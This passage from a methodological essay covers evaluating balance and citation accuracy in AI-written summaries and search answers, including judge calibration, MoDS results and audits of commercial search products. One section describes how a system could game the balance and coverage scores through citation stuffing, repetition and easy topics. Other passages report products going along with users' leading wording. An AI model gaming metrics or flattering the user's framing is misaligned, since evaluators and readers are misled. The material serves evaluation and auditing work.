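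Lee and colleagues' error rates can be reused on a new set of citations only if the judge's mistakes depend solely on whether a citation is accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's mistakes can also depend on which model's answers it is marking. Fiedler had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions and measured q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models made the better model appear worse, and the margin of error did not reveal the mistake.

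The same problem could arise between the two sides of a debate. Suppose a judge often overlooks missing conditions, and the critics' arguments have more conditions than the supporters'. In the example below, each side has the same number of citations, and the judge accepts every good one.

| | Citations for favourable views | Citations for critical views |
|---|---|---|
| Truly accurate | 90% | 70% |
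| Bad citations that the judge accepts | 20% | 80% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 92% | 94% |
| After one correction for both sides | 77% | 83% |
| After a separate correction for each side | 90% | 70% |

The summaries appear to treat both sides about equally well in the judge's uncorrected figures. Applying the same correction to both sides makes the error larger, putting the critics six points ahead when they are really 20 points behind. Only correcting each side separately recovers the 20-point gap.

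Even the corrected figures are sensitive to small errors when a judge is this poor. For the critical citations, q₀ + q₁ − 1 is only 0.2, so a one-point error in the reported figure becomes a five-point error in the corrected one. It would be better to have people check that side's citations.

### Situations in which judges are unreliable

Balepur and colleagues had Prometheus, a model built for evaluation, rate the coverage of summaries from 1 to 5 without the source documents. They acknowledge that it had to rely on its existing knowledge of each question. A judge without the documents could give the law school summary a good mark even though it omits document 8's point about who gets scholarships.

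Automatic judges may also be less reliable with long sources. The TREC judges read passages of about 500 to 1,000 characters, while the judge in *DeepTRACE* received the text of whole web pages, so good agreement with people on short passages doesn't guarantee good agreement on full pages. Thakur and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4o did better with one passage at a time than with several. It also sometimes overlooked the last part of a sentence and labelled the whole sentence as fully supported. An evaluator can test how a judge handles long sources by placing the same supporting line near the start, middle and end of a long page and checking whether the verdict changes.

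When a judge compares two summaries, the evaluator should run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. The evaluator should also test for the effect of length by lengthening a summary with restatements of its existing points. If its coverage score rises, the judge is partly rewarding length.

In *DeepTRACE*, GPT-5 judged its own search and deep research modes along with rival products. A second judge from another developer would help to rule out favouritism, though this setup alone isn't evidence of it.

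A second model is no substitute for people, however, because two models that make the same mistakes will agree with each other. When Llama 3.1 405B relabelled some of the TREC pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. The negative figure is partly a result of choosing only disagreements, since any label that matched GPT-4o's had to differ from the assessors'.

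Political lean is the most serious concern on a contested question. Even a metric built to check facts may lean politically, as AlignScore's ratings of the two summaries about Barr's testimony suggest. An evaluator could test for this directly with mirrored examples. One source might argue that law school is a bad investment for people who borrow the full price, and another that it is a good investment for people with a full scholarship. Each source would be paired with a summary sentence that leaves out the condition, so the judge should reject both sentences. If it rejects the sentences on one side much more often than those on the other over a few hundred such pairs, it favours a side.

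### People are an imperfect yardstick

People often disagree about what an author's main arguments are. When Ri and colleagues had pairs of political science students mark key points in the same articles, on average 67% of one student's excerpts overlapped with the other's, compared with 24% for randomly placed highlights. For the much shorter summaries, the figures were 92% and 65%. In the test of twelve metrics, only one person annotated each collection of articles, so the "true" coverage scores partly reflect that person's choices.

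People also make mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed. Where the assessors had not seen GPT-4o's label, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessors 31%. Some assessors had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others seemed to rely on what they already knew about the subject. Part of GPT-4o's apparent leniency was probably due to the assessors' mistakes, though one person's labels aren't enough to establish who was right.

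Showing people the judge's labels is not a good remedy for low agreement. Assessors agreed with GPT-4o 56% of the time when they couldn't see its labels and 72% of the time, on a separate set of topics, when they could. The labels may have helped assessors notice things, or assessors may have deferred to them, and the agreement rate doesn't show which happened.

A further problem with judging balance is that committed supporters of opposing sides tend to see the same report as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In the best-known experiment, published in 1985, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre, and each group thought it was slanted against their side.

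The mix of raters can therefore decide the result. Suppose people rate a summary about law school from −3 (slanted towards the critics) to +3 (slanted towards the supporters), and supporters give it −1 on average while critics give it +1. The overall average is 0, or perfect balance, if the panel is evenly split, but −0.6 if it has eight supporters and two critics. A judge tuned to match the second panel would learn to give better scores to summaries that favour law school.

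Raters from both sides are still needed, because they know their own arguments best. Their answers are more useful when the question is narrower than whether the summary is fair. For example, a critic of law school can say whether sentence B3 states a view critics hold, and point to the missing condition. Other people can check that answer against document 7, but they can't check a general feeling of bias that way.

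### A procedure for validating a judge

1. Decide what counts as an error before anyone labels anything. For support, state whether a missing condition is a failure and how to treat partial support.
2. Sample from the summaries under evaluation, in the same units that the score uses. Divide the items by side and by the judge's verdict, and aim for at least 100 in each of the four groups. Rejected citations may be rare, in which case take all of them. Record how many items each group contains in the full evaluation.
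3. Have at least one rater from each side label every item, with the judge's verdict and the name of the system hidden. Give them the full source, since a condition may appear several paragraphs away from the claim.
4. Report how often the raters agree with each other before they discuss anything. Let someone who knows the subject settle the remaining disagreements, and keep a list of them.
5. For each side, calculate how often the judge accepts a bad item and how often it rejects a good one, weighting each group by its size in the full evaluation. Publish the counts as well as the overall agreement.
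6. Correct each side's score separately and give a margin of error. With 100 accepted citations per side and an error rate of about 15%, the difference between the sides' error rates has a margin of about ten points either way. Four times as many citations would halve it.
7. Repeat the check for each system if the evaluation ranks systems, because a judge may be more lenient with some than with others.
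8. Run the tests for order, length and mirrored arguments, and repeat the whole procedure whenever the judge model or its prompt changes.

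## Comparing systems and reading the scores together

A system's score means little unless other systems have summarised the same documents. Balepur and colleagues compared two versions of their own system, MoDS, with eight others. Their results are a good test of how to read the scores together, because a system often improves its score on one measure by changing something that affects its score on another.

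### How MoDS works

MoDS imitates a panel discussion. Each document has a "speaker", a copy of the model that sees passages from that document only, and another copy acts as moderator. On the law school question, it would work like this:

1. A search tool picks the three passages in each document that are most relevant to the question. The model uses them to plan the topics, such as careers and cost.
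2. For each topic, the moderator reads three passages from every document, chooses the documents with something to contribute and writes a separate question for each. It might ask document 8 who gets scholarships and document 7 how graduates of low-ranked schools fare.
3. Each chosen speaker finds the three passages that best fit its question, then lists facts that support yes and facts that support no.
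4. The system files the facts in an outline by topic, document and stance, and the model writes the summary from the outline. MoDS-Topic writes each paragraph with a separate prompt, while MoDS-All writes them all at once.

The rivals cover the usual ways of summarising many documents:

- The long prompt contains every document in full.
- RAG-All and RAG-Doc put only relevant passages in the prompt. RAG-All takes the best passages overall, and RAG-Doc takes the best three from each document.
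- Hierarchical merging summarises each document separately, then combines the summaries.
- Incremental-All and Incremental-Topic go through the documents one at a time and update the paragraphs as they go. They differ in whether they polish the paragraphs together or separately.
- Cluster and RAG+Cluster sort documents or passages into groups and write a paragraph about each group.

All ten systems used the same GPT-4 model from November 2023, so the scores compare ways of organising the work. Each system ran once on each question. Balepur and colleagues presented the results in April 2025, and the model is now several generations old.

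### Results with three topics

These are the results for ConflictingQA. For equal balance, lower is better.

| System | Coverage, summary | Equal balance, summary | Coverage, paragraph | Equal balance, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoDS-Topic | 0.896 | 0.100 | 0.606 | 0.165 |
| MoDS-All | 0.866 | 0.106 | 0.542 | 0.190 |
| Hierarchical merging | 0.816 | 0.096 | 0.368 | 0.314 |
| RAG+Cluster | 0.769 | 0.133 | 0.391 | 0.281 |
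| RAG-Doc | 0.753 | 0.136 | 0.374 | 0.302 |
| Cluster | 0.714 | 0.120 | 0.350 | 0.302 |
| RAG-All | 0.657 | 0.166 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| Incremental-Topic | 0.564 | 0.229 | 0.421 | 0.280 |
| Long prompt | 0.524 | 0.205 | 0.257 | 0.382 |
| Incremental-All | 0.504 | 0.247 | 0.347 | 0.302 |

In paragraphs, MoDS-Topic has a clear lead on both measures. Over whole summaries, hierarchical merging is level with it on balance.

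Whole-summary scores hide differences because they count each cited document once, wherever the summary cites it. Suppose a careers paragraph cites documents 1, 2 and 3, and a cost paragraph cites documents 7, 8 and 9. Each paragraph gets the worst possible score, 0.693, but the summary gets a perfect 0. If a system cites nearly every document, its citations will also be split much like the collection. Each question has an average of 10.5 documents, of which hierarchical merging cites about 8.5 and MoDS-Topic about 9.4, so neither system's summaries can lean much further than the documents do.

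The paragraphs differ because hierarchical merging uses each of its cited documents in 1.4 paragraphs on average, while MoDS-Topic uses each of its cited documents in 2.0. Someone who reads only the paragraph on cost therefore gets about four sources from hierarchical merging and six from MoDS-Topic.

### How much of the balance comes from citing more

In the table, the systems that cite more documents nearly always have better balance scores. Chance alone would produce much of this pattern. Suppose a coin flip decides which side each cited document comes from. Three documents all land on the same side a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the expected equal-balance score is

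0.25 × 0.693 + 0.75 × 0.057 = 0.216.

With six documents it is 0.094. A system with no preference for either side would therefore more than halve its score by citing six documents instead of three. (This baseline and the comparisons that follow are new calculations, not results from the paper.)

| System | Documents cited per paragraph | Expected from coin flips | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
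| MoDS-Topic | 6.3 | 0.094 | 0.165 | 0.071 |
| MoDS-All | 5.7 | 0.094 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
| Incremental-Topic | 4.4 | 0.152 | 0.280 | 0.128 |
| Hierarchical merging | 3.9 | 0.152 | 0.314 | 0.162 |
| Long prompt | 2.7 | 0.216 | 0.382 | 0.166 |

The long prompt and MoDS-Topic differ by 0.217, and coin flips would account for 0.122 of that, more than half. The true share is probably larger, because the calculation rounds the long prompt's 2.7 documents up to three and some of that prompt's paragraphs must cite only one or two. The expected score is 0.693 for one document and 0.347 for two.

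MoDS-Topic still has the smallest difference from chance, so part of its advantage is real. Hierarchical merging's advantage over the long prompt almost disappears.

Every system in the table does worse than the coin. A likely reason is that documents on one topic tend to take the same side. Most articles about student debt, for example, are probably critical of law school. The documents' uneven split doesn't explain the result, because drawing at random from ten documents, split six to four for half the questions and seven to three for the rest, gives almost the same baseline (0.216 for three documents and 0.092 for six).

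Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common measures of disparity between groups come out too high when some groups have few observations. One of these measures, the variance, on average equals the true variance between groups plus the average sampling variance. When they corrected for this on a standard income dataset, differences that had looked statistically significant no longer were. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) describes similar effects of sample size on fairness metrics for classifiers.

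An evaluator can build a better baseline than the coin from the actual documents:

1. Count the documents that a paragraph cites.
2. Draw that many at random from the documents supplied for the question, calculate the balance score, and average over a few thousand draws.
3. Subtract the average from the paragraph's actual score.
4. Average the differences over each question's paragraphs, then over the questions.

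The law school summary cites five documents, four of them favourable, and scores 0.193. Random draws of five from the same ten documents average 0.081, so the summary is more one-sided than the average draw. But 29% of the draws are at least as uneven, so a single summary is weak evidence that the system favours one side.

An evaluator can also compare two systems directly by randomly dropping citations from the one that cites more until both have the same number, then scoring them again. If that system's lead disappears, the lead came from citing more.

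A reader is still better off with six cited sources than three if each adds something, but that improvement belongs under coverage. Counting it again as balance makes the system look better than it is.

### What readers thought

Balepur and colleagues also recruited 76 people in the United States to rate summaries by four of the systems on a scale of 1 to 5. Three to five people rated each summary. In each cell below, the first figure is for whole summaries and the second is for single paragraphs.

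| System | Balance, ConflictingQA | Balance, DebateQFS | Readability, ConflictingQA | Readability, DebateQFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoDS-Topic | 4.04 / 3.93 | 4.03 / 3.84 | 4.45 / 4.39 | 4.43 / 4.21 |
| Hierarchical merging | 3.94 / 3.85 | 3.70 / 3.10 | 4.63 / 4.43 | 4.46 / 4.23 |
| Incremental-Topic | 3.94 / 3.13 | 3.51 / 3.01 | 4.29 / 4.21 | 4.53 / 4.28 |
| Long prompt | 3.54 / 2.65 | 3.55 / 2.78 | 4.40 / 4.45 | 4.44 / 4.44 |

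The ratings support the main result. Readers found MoDS-Topic the most balanced in every comparison, and its lead over the long prompt was much larger for paragraphs than for whole summaries.

Readers' ratings don't follow the citation scores closely in the middle of the ranking. On ConflictingQA, Incremental-Topic has a slightly better equal-balance score than hierarchical merging (0.280 against 0.314), but readers rated it far less balanced (3.13 against 3.85). They rated hierarchical merging and MoDS-Topic almost the same on that dataset, although the citation scores differ by a factor of nearly two.

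The raters' judgments and the citation score measure different things. The raters had to judge whether the text used counterarguments to present both sides, so they could give credit for objections reported from favourable articles. The citation score can't count those objections. But readers can miss a slant that shows only when the text is compared with its sources, such as the one created by the missing condition in sentence B3.

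A stricter rating task would help by tying the verdict to particular opinions. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025), raters get a list of opinions from positive and negative product reviews and check whether each summary mentions each one before deciding which summary is fairer. But the instructions also tell raters to ignore factual errors, which would be a mistake on a contested question, because sentence B3 could then count as a fair mention of the critics.

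### Which parts of MoDS matter

Balepur and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. Replacing the separate speakers with a single prompt containing passages from all the documents had the largest effect, reducing the share of documents in each part of the outline from 79% to 47% and the number of facts from 30 to 13. Giving every speaker the same question instead of a tailored one reduced the number of facts by only about three.

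The outline also increased coverage. In versions where every speaker answers on every topic, paragraphs written from an outline covered 75% of the documents, compared with 60% when the system kept updating ordinary paragraphs.

Their balance figures for these tests are less useful, because the full system's figures are probably mislabelled proportional-balance scores, while the others look like equal-balance scores. For instance, the system without tailored questions cites 89% of the ConflictingQA documents and scores 0.10 over whole summaries. That would be a surprisingly poor proportional score for such high coverage, but it matches the full system's equal-balance score. If 0.10 is an equal-balance score, tailoring the questions did not improve balance on that dataset.

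The most informative rival appears only in the paper's appendix. Ordinary hierarchical merging writes all its paragraphs together, so Balepur and colleagues also ran a version that repeats the whole process for each topic. With five topics, the paragraph scores were:

| System | Coverage, ConflictingQA | Equal balance, ConflictingQA | Coverage, DebateQFS | Equal balance, DebateQFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
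| Hierarchical merging | 0.295 | 0.367 | 0.290 | 0.371 |
| Hierarchical merging for each topic | 0.577 | 0.195 | 0.467 | 0.240 |
| MoDS-Topic | 0.592 | 0.166 | 0.579 | 0.142 |

On ConflictingQA, merging topic by topic closes 95% of the gap in coverage and 86% of the gap in balance. On DebateQFS it closes about 60% of each. Much of MoDS-Topic's lead over ordinary merging therefore comes from reading the documents afresh for each topic, which doesn't require a moderator or an outline. MoDS-Topic does this more cheaply, at $0.71 per ConflictingQA question compared with $1.91. (With three topics, the ConflictingQA figures for this rival are identical to those for MoDS on a smaller model, which looks like a copying error, so the five-topic figures are safer.)

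These gains may not carry over to newer models. Research on a related idea, debate between models, gives mixed results. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), one debate method beat a single model on most datasets, but another averaged 38.2 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 51.0 for the model alone. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites several evaluations in which debate did not reliably beat a single well-prompted model. The comparison is loose, since MoDS's speakers never reply to each other and *M3MAD-Bench* uses questions with correct answers. Still, anyone considering such a system should first try a current model with one careful prompt, because the main argument for the added complexity is the long prompt's weakness in 2023.

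### Raising the scores without a better summary

The simplest way to game the equal-balance score is to cite one document from each side in every paragraph. This gives a perfect score, which would beat every system in the comparison. The low coverage score makes this detectable, since citing two documents out of ten scores only 0.2.

Citation stuffing raises coverage, and it also improves balance if the extra documents come from the smaller side. Balepur and colleagues' citation accuracy check catches only the extra citations that don't support the sentence.

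This check is harder to apply to long sentences. One sentence in MoDS-Topic's summary on law school says that some documents report more hiring by law firms while others describe a surplus of graduates. It ends with seven citations in a row, so a reader can't tell which document makes which claim. A document about the surplus probably doesn't support the claim about hiring. A strict judge that tested each citation separately would reject many of them, whereas a lenient one would accept all seven.

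Human ratings don't reliably catch stuffing either. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes by users who compared answers from AI search systems. Users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in a model that predicts the votes). Specialists seem less impressed by the number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,249 choices by researchers between answers to scientific questions. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the diversity of sources raised it by 1.8. Four automatic judges, which couldn't open the sources, rewarded diversity more strongly, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. A system that cites a wide range of sources could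 therefore score well with an automatic judge without using those sources well.

*DR Tulu* (2025) and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which train models to write research reports, offer a partial remedy. Their training rewards score citations claim by claim for recall and precision, so irrelevant citations and uncited factual claims lower the score. *DR Tulu* also checks that each citation leads to a real source. Redundant citations would still pass, so an evaluation of contested questions should also remove them before scoring or limit the number of citations per sentence.

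Extra sentences give a system more places to put citations. Every system kept almost exactly to Balepur and colleagues' limit of three sentences per paragraph, but a word limit would be stricter because a system can pack several claims into one sentence.

Repetition also raises paragraph coverage. MoDS-Topic's summary on EU expansion gives the same estimate of economic gains, €10 billion for old members and €23 billion for new ones, in its first and third paragraphs. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording between paragraphs, was 0.69 for MoDS-Topic and 0.58 for hierarchical merging. Evaluators should report self-BLEU or a similar measure alongside paragraph coverage.

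A system that chooses its own topics can pick easy ones. Nearly every document on law school mentions cost, but few discuss stress, so a paragraph on cost will usually have better coverage. To test for this, Balepur and colleagues gave MoDS-Topic's topics to the other systems that could use them. The long prompt's paragraph coverage rose only from 0.257 to 0.266, and its equal-balance score, where lower is better, fell only from 0.382 to 0.361, so easy topics don't explain MoDS-Topic's lead. In a new evaluation, it would be simpler to have people choose the topics in advance and give every system the same list.

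### What to report

Each score should appear separately, because an average can hide a low score on one measure. Balepur and colleagues point out that MoDS-Topic has the highest average of readability and balance in three of four comparisons. In one of those three, on DebateQFS paragraphs, its readability is the lowest of the four systems, which would matter to someone choosing a system for hurried readers. Averages also depend on arbitrary weights. A system with 95% citation accuracy and 50% coverage ties with one at 70% and 75% if the two measures count equally, and wins if accuracy counts double.

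Every comparison also needs an interval that reflects the choice of questions. One method is the bootstrap:

1. Draw as many questions as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement.
2. Calculate the difference between two systems' average scores on those questions.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

All the paragraphs on a question should stay together because they share the same documents. Comparing the systems question by question is usually more precise than the two-sample tests that Balepur and colleagues used, because some questions are hard for every system. If the difference between two systems had a standard deviation of 0.2 across the 290 questions, the margin of error would be about ±0.023. The gap of 0.004 between hierarchical merging and MoDS-Topic over whole summaries would then be too small to show that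 either system is better. Lum and colleagues warn that bootstrap intervals can miss the true value when the measure itself is inflated, so the chance baseline should be subtracted before this calculation. Running each system several times would show how much its output varies on the same question.

A system may summarise an evenly divided set of documents well but omit the smaller side of an uneven one, so it also helps to separate questions by how evenly their documents divide. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in news summaries, compares results for balanced sets of articles with results for all the available articles. It gives separate figures for equal balance, proportional balance and coverage of the people and organisations in the news.

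Finally, results should appear by side. Cunningham and colleagues do something similar for parliamentary debates when they compare the arguments for and against each proposal with those in the summary. For the law school summary, a report by side would look like this:

| Measure | Supporters | Critics | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that support their sentence | 5 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 7 |
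| Documents cited | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 5 of 10 |
| Documents cited accurately | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Key points covered | 5 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 11 |

The critics' column shows that the summary contains none of the critics' arguments as they made them. With only the last column to go on, the summary would seem merely incomplete.

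## Auditing search and research products that the public uses

When someone asks a chatbot whether law school is worth it, the product searches the web, picks some pages and writes an answer from them. An auditor can check the citations and count the sides presented in the answer. But measuring document coverage and proportional balance requires a list of the documents the model could have used, and users rarely see one.

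Answers can also change from day to day. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, repeating one of the company's chatbot audits weeks later will probably give different results, partly because new reporting has appeared. A user's subscription, location and language affect the results too. Before the 2024 US election, MIT researchers put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily for four months, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. Their paper, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), reports that answers varied over the season and with the identity the prompt gave the user.

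If a product gives a one-sided answer in 60% of runs, an auditor who asks once has a 40% chance of calling it balanced. It is better to ask each question several times over several days and report the rate. For every answer, the auditor should save:

- the exact question, with the date and time
- the product, mode and model version, and the account's subscription, location and language
- the searches that the product ran and the pages they returned, if it shows them
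- the cited pages, as copies
- the full answer.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used browser scripts to collect this kind of material for DeepTRACE, because the companies' programming interfaces didn't supply all of it.

### Separating the search from the summary

A slant can arise when the product searches, when it chooses which pages to cite or when it writes. An auditor can find out where by comparing the split between the sides at each stage. The auditor first builds a reference collection by searching for each side separately. Suppose two products both produce the law school summary, and the reference collection is the ten documents from the example.

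| Stage | Product A, yes / no | Product B, yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| Reference collection | 6 / 4 (60% yes) | 6 / 4 (60% yes) |
| Pages the search returned | 8 / 2 (80% yes) | 6 / 4 (60% yes) |
| Pages the answer cites | 4 / 1 (80% yes) | 4 / 1 (80% yes) |
| Sentences in the answer | 5 / 1 (83% yes) | 5 / 1 (83% yes) |

Product A's search returned too few critics, while Product B's search found them but its model left most of them out of the summary. Users see the same text from both products, but changing the search would help A and do little for B.

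Auditors can get stronger evidence of whether a slant comes from a product's search or its model by replacing one at a time. To replace the search, the auditor can upload a fixed, balanced set of pages and ask the product to answer from those alone. If the slant disappears, the search probably caused it. To replace the model, the auditor can give the pages the product found to a different model and see whether its summary leans the same way. These tests are imperfect because a product may handle uploaded files differently from search results.

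When a product hides the pages it found but didn't cite, an ordinary search engine can provide a rough comparison. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard compared the sources AI answers cited with the links search engines returned. State-controlled and state-aligned media appeared at similar rates in both. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the test defined failure differently for each. A chatbot failed if, for instance, it repeated a false story as true, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

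### How true documents can produce a one-sided answer

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of the documents directly in October 2026. They used 210 controversial questions on 42 topics and a document collection that included arguments from ProCon. For each topic, they added two to seven short documents that all took the same side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and, after review, judged that all of them were one-sided and that their sources supported every checkable claim.

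A search tool then passed five documents to a model, which had to answer from those alone. Another model labelled each answer as favourable, neutral or critical, which gives

stance score = (favourable answers − critical answers) / all labelled answers.

The score runs from −1 to +1 and leaves out refusals. The next table gives the results when the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the ProCon documents on a topic.

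| Model | Favourable documents added | Critical documents added | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.413 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.788 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.809 |

All four models leaned the same way as the added documents. The gap column is the most useful because a model may have a lean of its own, and Yang and colleagues didn't publish scores for these models without added documents.

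Yang and colleagues didn't check the citations in the skewed answers, but an answer that accurately reports five favourable articles would pass a citation check. It would also have perfect proportional balance when measured against the pages the model received.

They also ran a version of the swap test on a fifth model, Claude Opus 4.8. With favourable documents added, its score was +0.373. Telling it to weigh both sides even-handedly lowered this to +0.256. Giving it two favourable documents, two critical ones and a neutral one lowered it to +0.153, and doing both lowered it to +0.024. With critical documents added, the instruction barely helped (−0.325 to −0.291), while balancing the documents removed nearly all of the lean. A model that has to work only from the documents can't report arguments they don't contain.

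The effect could be smaller in real products. The prompt limited the model to three to five sentences and told it not to call the documents insufficient, whereas a research product can search again. Models also wrote the added documents, which were 45 to 82 words long.

Like Coverage Parity, the stance score lets one-sided answers in opposite directions cancel out. Without any added documents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.043 on 210 answers, which means it gave nine more favourable answers than critical ones. That score could come from nine favourable answers and 201 neutral ones, or from 109 favourable, 100 critical and one neutral, in which case almost every reader would get a one-sided answer.

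The same test suggests that the average misses something. Balancing the documents and adding the instruction barely changed the score, from +0.043 to +0.033. But a judge's rating of how well the answers covered the relevant arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, and two human raters also preferred the new answers' coverage. Auditors who use a stance score should publish the three counts behind it.

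### What DeepTRACE found

DeepTRACE measures each answer separately, so opposite leans can't cancel out. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research products. Of these, 168 were debate questions from ProCon and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. The results date from August 27, 2025. These are the figures for six of the products:

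| Product | One-sided answers | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 79.1% | 12.5% | 142 |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 53 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 58.0% | 97.5% | 30 |
| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 31.4% | 58.9% | 35 |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 24 |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 62.1% | 90.2% | 37 |

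The other three were the ordinary search modes of You.com, Bing and Perplexity. They also gave one-sided answers to at least half of the debate questions, and Perplexity did so for more than 83%.

These failure rates are high for such an easy test, but they are less reliable for ranking the products. With 168 questions, each rate has a margin of error of up to about eight percentage points, so the gap between GPT-5's deep research mode and YouChat could be due to chance. GPT-5's deep research mode also had an advantage because its answers were by far the longest.

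Some of the other figures are doubtful. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text, and whether it is rated "borderline" or "problematic" depends on which figure is right. GPT-5's deep research mode scores 87.5% on three measures and 12.5% on a fourth, which looks like a copying error. Perplexity's 58% citation accuracy seems inconsistent with having 97.5% of its relevant statements unsupported. Both figures could be right only if most of its correct citations belong to sentences that the judge classed as filler, but the judge's instructions describe cited sentences as almost never filler.

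The wording of the questions matters more. One of them is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and the obvious way to answer it is to list reasons. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5's deep research mode why we should ban bottled water, it gave mainly arguments for a ban, and when they asked why we should not, it gave arguments against one. The audit therefore measures a mixture of the product's own lean and its tendency to go along with the user. Going along isn't always wrong, since a student preparing for a debate may want only one side's arguments.

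Asking every question in both directions separates the two. Let f be the balance of an answer's statements, from −1 (all no) to +1 (all yes), when the question leans towards yes, and g the balance when it leans towards no. Then:

product's own lean = (f + g) / 2

agreement with the wording = (f − g) / 2

Suppose a product scores +0.8 on "Why is law school worth it?" and −0.4 on "Why is law school a waste of money?" Its own lean is +0.2 and its agreement with the wording is 0.6, so most of what looks like bias in either answer comes from the question's wording. A third, neutral wording would show how the product answers people who don't reveal a preference.

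Anyone who wants to cite DeepTRACE's figures for current products should rerun the questions first, because they describe versions from August 2025.

### Which cited pages the summary uses

A product can cite sources from both sides but draw on only one side for its answer. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined how much of an answer each cited page supports. They used 11,000 real Google queries to compare GPT-4o mini with and without web search, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and ordinary Google results. They also tested Perplexity's search with a Grok model.

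For a sample of 1,100 queries per system, the researchers applied Equal Coverage to individual cited pages rather than to the sides of a debate. A score of 0 therefore means the answer reflects every cited page equally.

Google's AI Overviews scored 0.177 and GPT with search scored 0.164, which suggests that AI Overviews draw on their sources slightly less evenly. But Google produced an AI Overview for only 57.8% of the queries, and on the 338 queries where both systems had a usable score, the difference could be due to chance.

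Coverage varied more clearly with the type of page. The next table shows how many percentage points each type's coverage was above or below the average for pages cited for the same query.

| Kind of page | GPT with search | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| Government | −4.2 | −3.5 |
| Negative in tone | −3.7 (not significant) | −13.8 |
| Social media and forums | Almost never cited | −22.1 |

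This could matter a great deal for questions about law school. If disappointed graduates post on Reddit while law schools publish on their own websites, an overview could cite both but take nearly all its content from the schools. Counting cited documents by stance would still make the overview look balanced.

Huang and colleagues also found that coverage was lower for pages under 200 words, by 13 points for GPT and 18 for AI Overviews. Most of this gap comes from the method, which keeps only the best-matching chunk of each page and so gives long pages more chances to match. When they averaged over the chunks instead, the gap nearly disappeared.

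They also report that GPT used 40% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", when it searched than when it didn't. They suggest that search products sound more certain than their sources warrant. That may be true, but they didn't compare the answers with the cited pages. A better test would compare each sentence with the passage it cites and count the hedges that the sentence leaves out.

The queries date from around 2018 and mostly ask for facts. Huang and colleagues didn't label stances, so the results show which kinds of source a summary favours, but an auditor would still have to find out which side those sources take.

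### Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and obtained 7,583 overviews. A model split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the text of the pages its overview cited. They found that about one in nine claims lacked support, a figure Petrova (2026) reported in November 2026 in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*.

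| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| A page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The pages support it in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| The pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to the headline figure of 11.0%. These claims may still be true, even those that no cited page mentions. Cited pages are also likely to conflict on a contested question, which is a fault only if the overview hides the conflict.

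The true rate could be lower than 11.0%. Xu and colleagues didn't read cited pages on sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures also change before a crawler can save the page, so correct claims about them can look unsupported.

It could also be higher. A claim passed if any cited page supported it, even if a reader would have to open all of them to find the right one. People checked only 20 verdicts of each kind and found one of the 20 "clear" verdicts too generous, which is compatible with an error rate anywhere from nearly 0 to about 25%. Because "clear" verdicts cover 85% of the claims, even a modest error rate among them would matter.

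About 6% of political claims were unsupported, a lower share than average. But only 162 of the overviews were about politics, and more than half of the searches were about sports. Google showed an overview for 7.5% of political searches, compared with 64.7% of searches worded as questions. The study therefore contains little about contested questions, and it doesn't measure balance.

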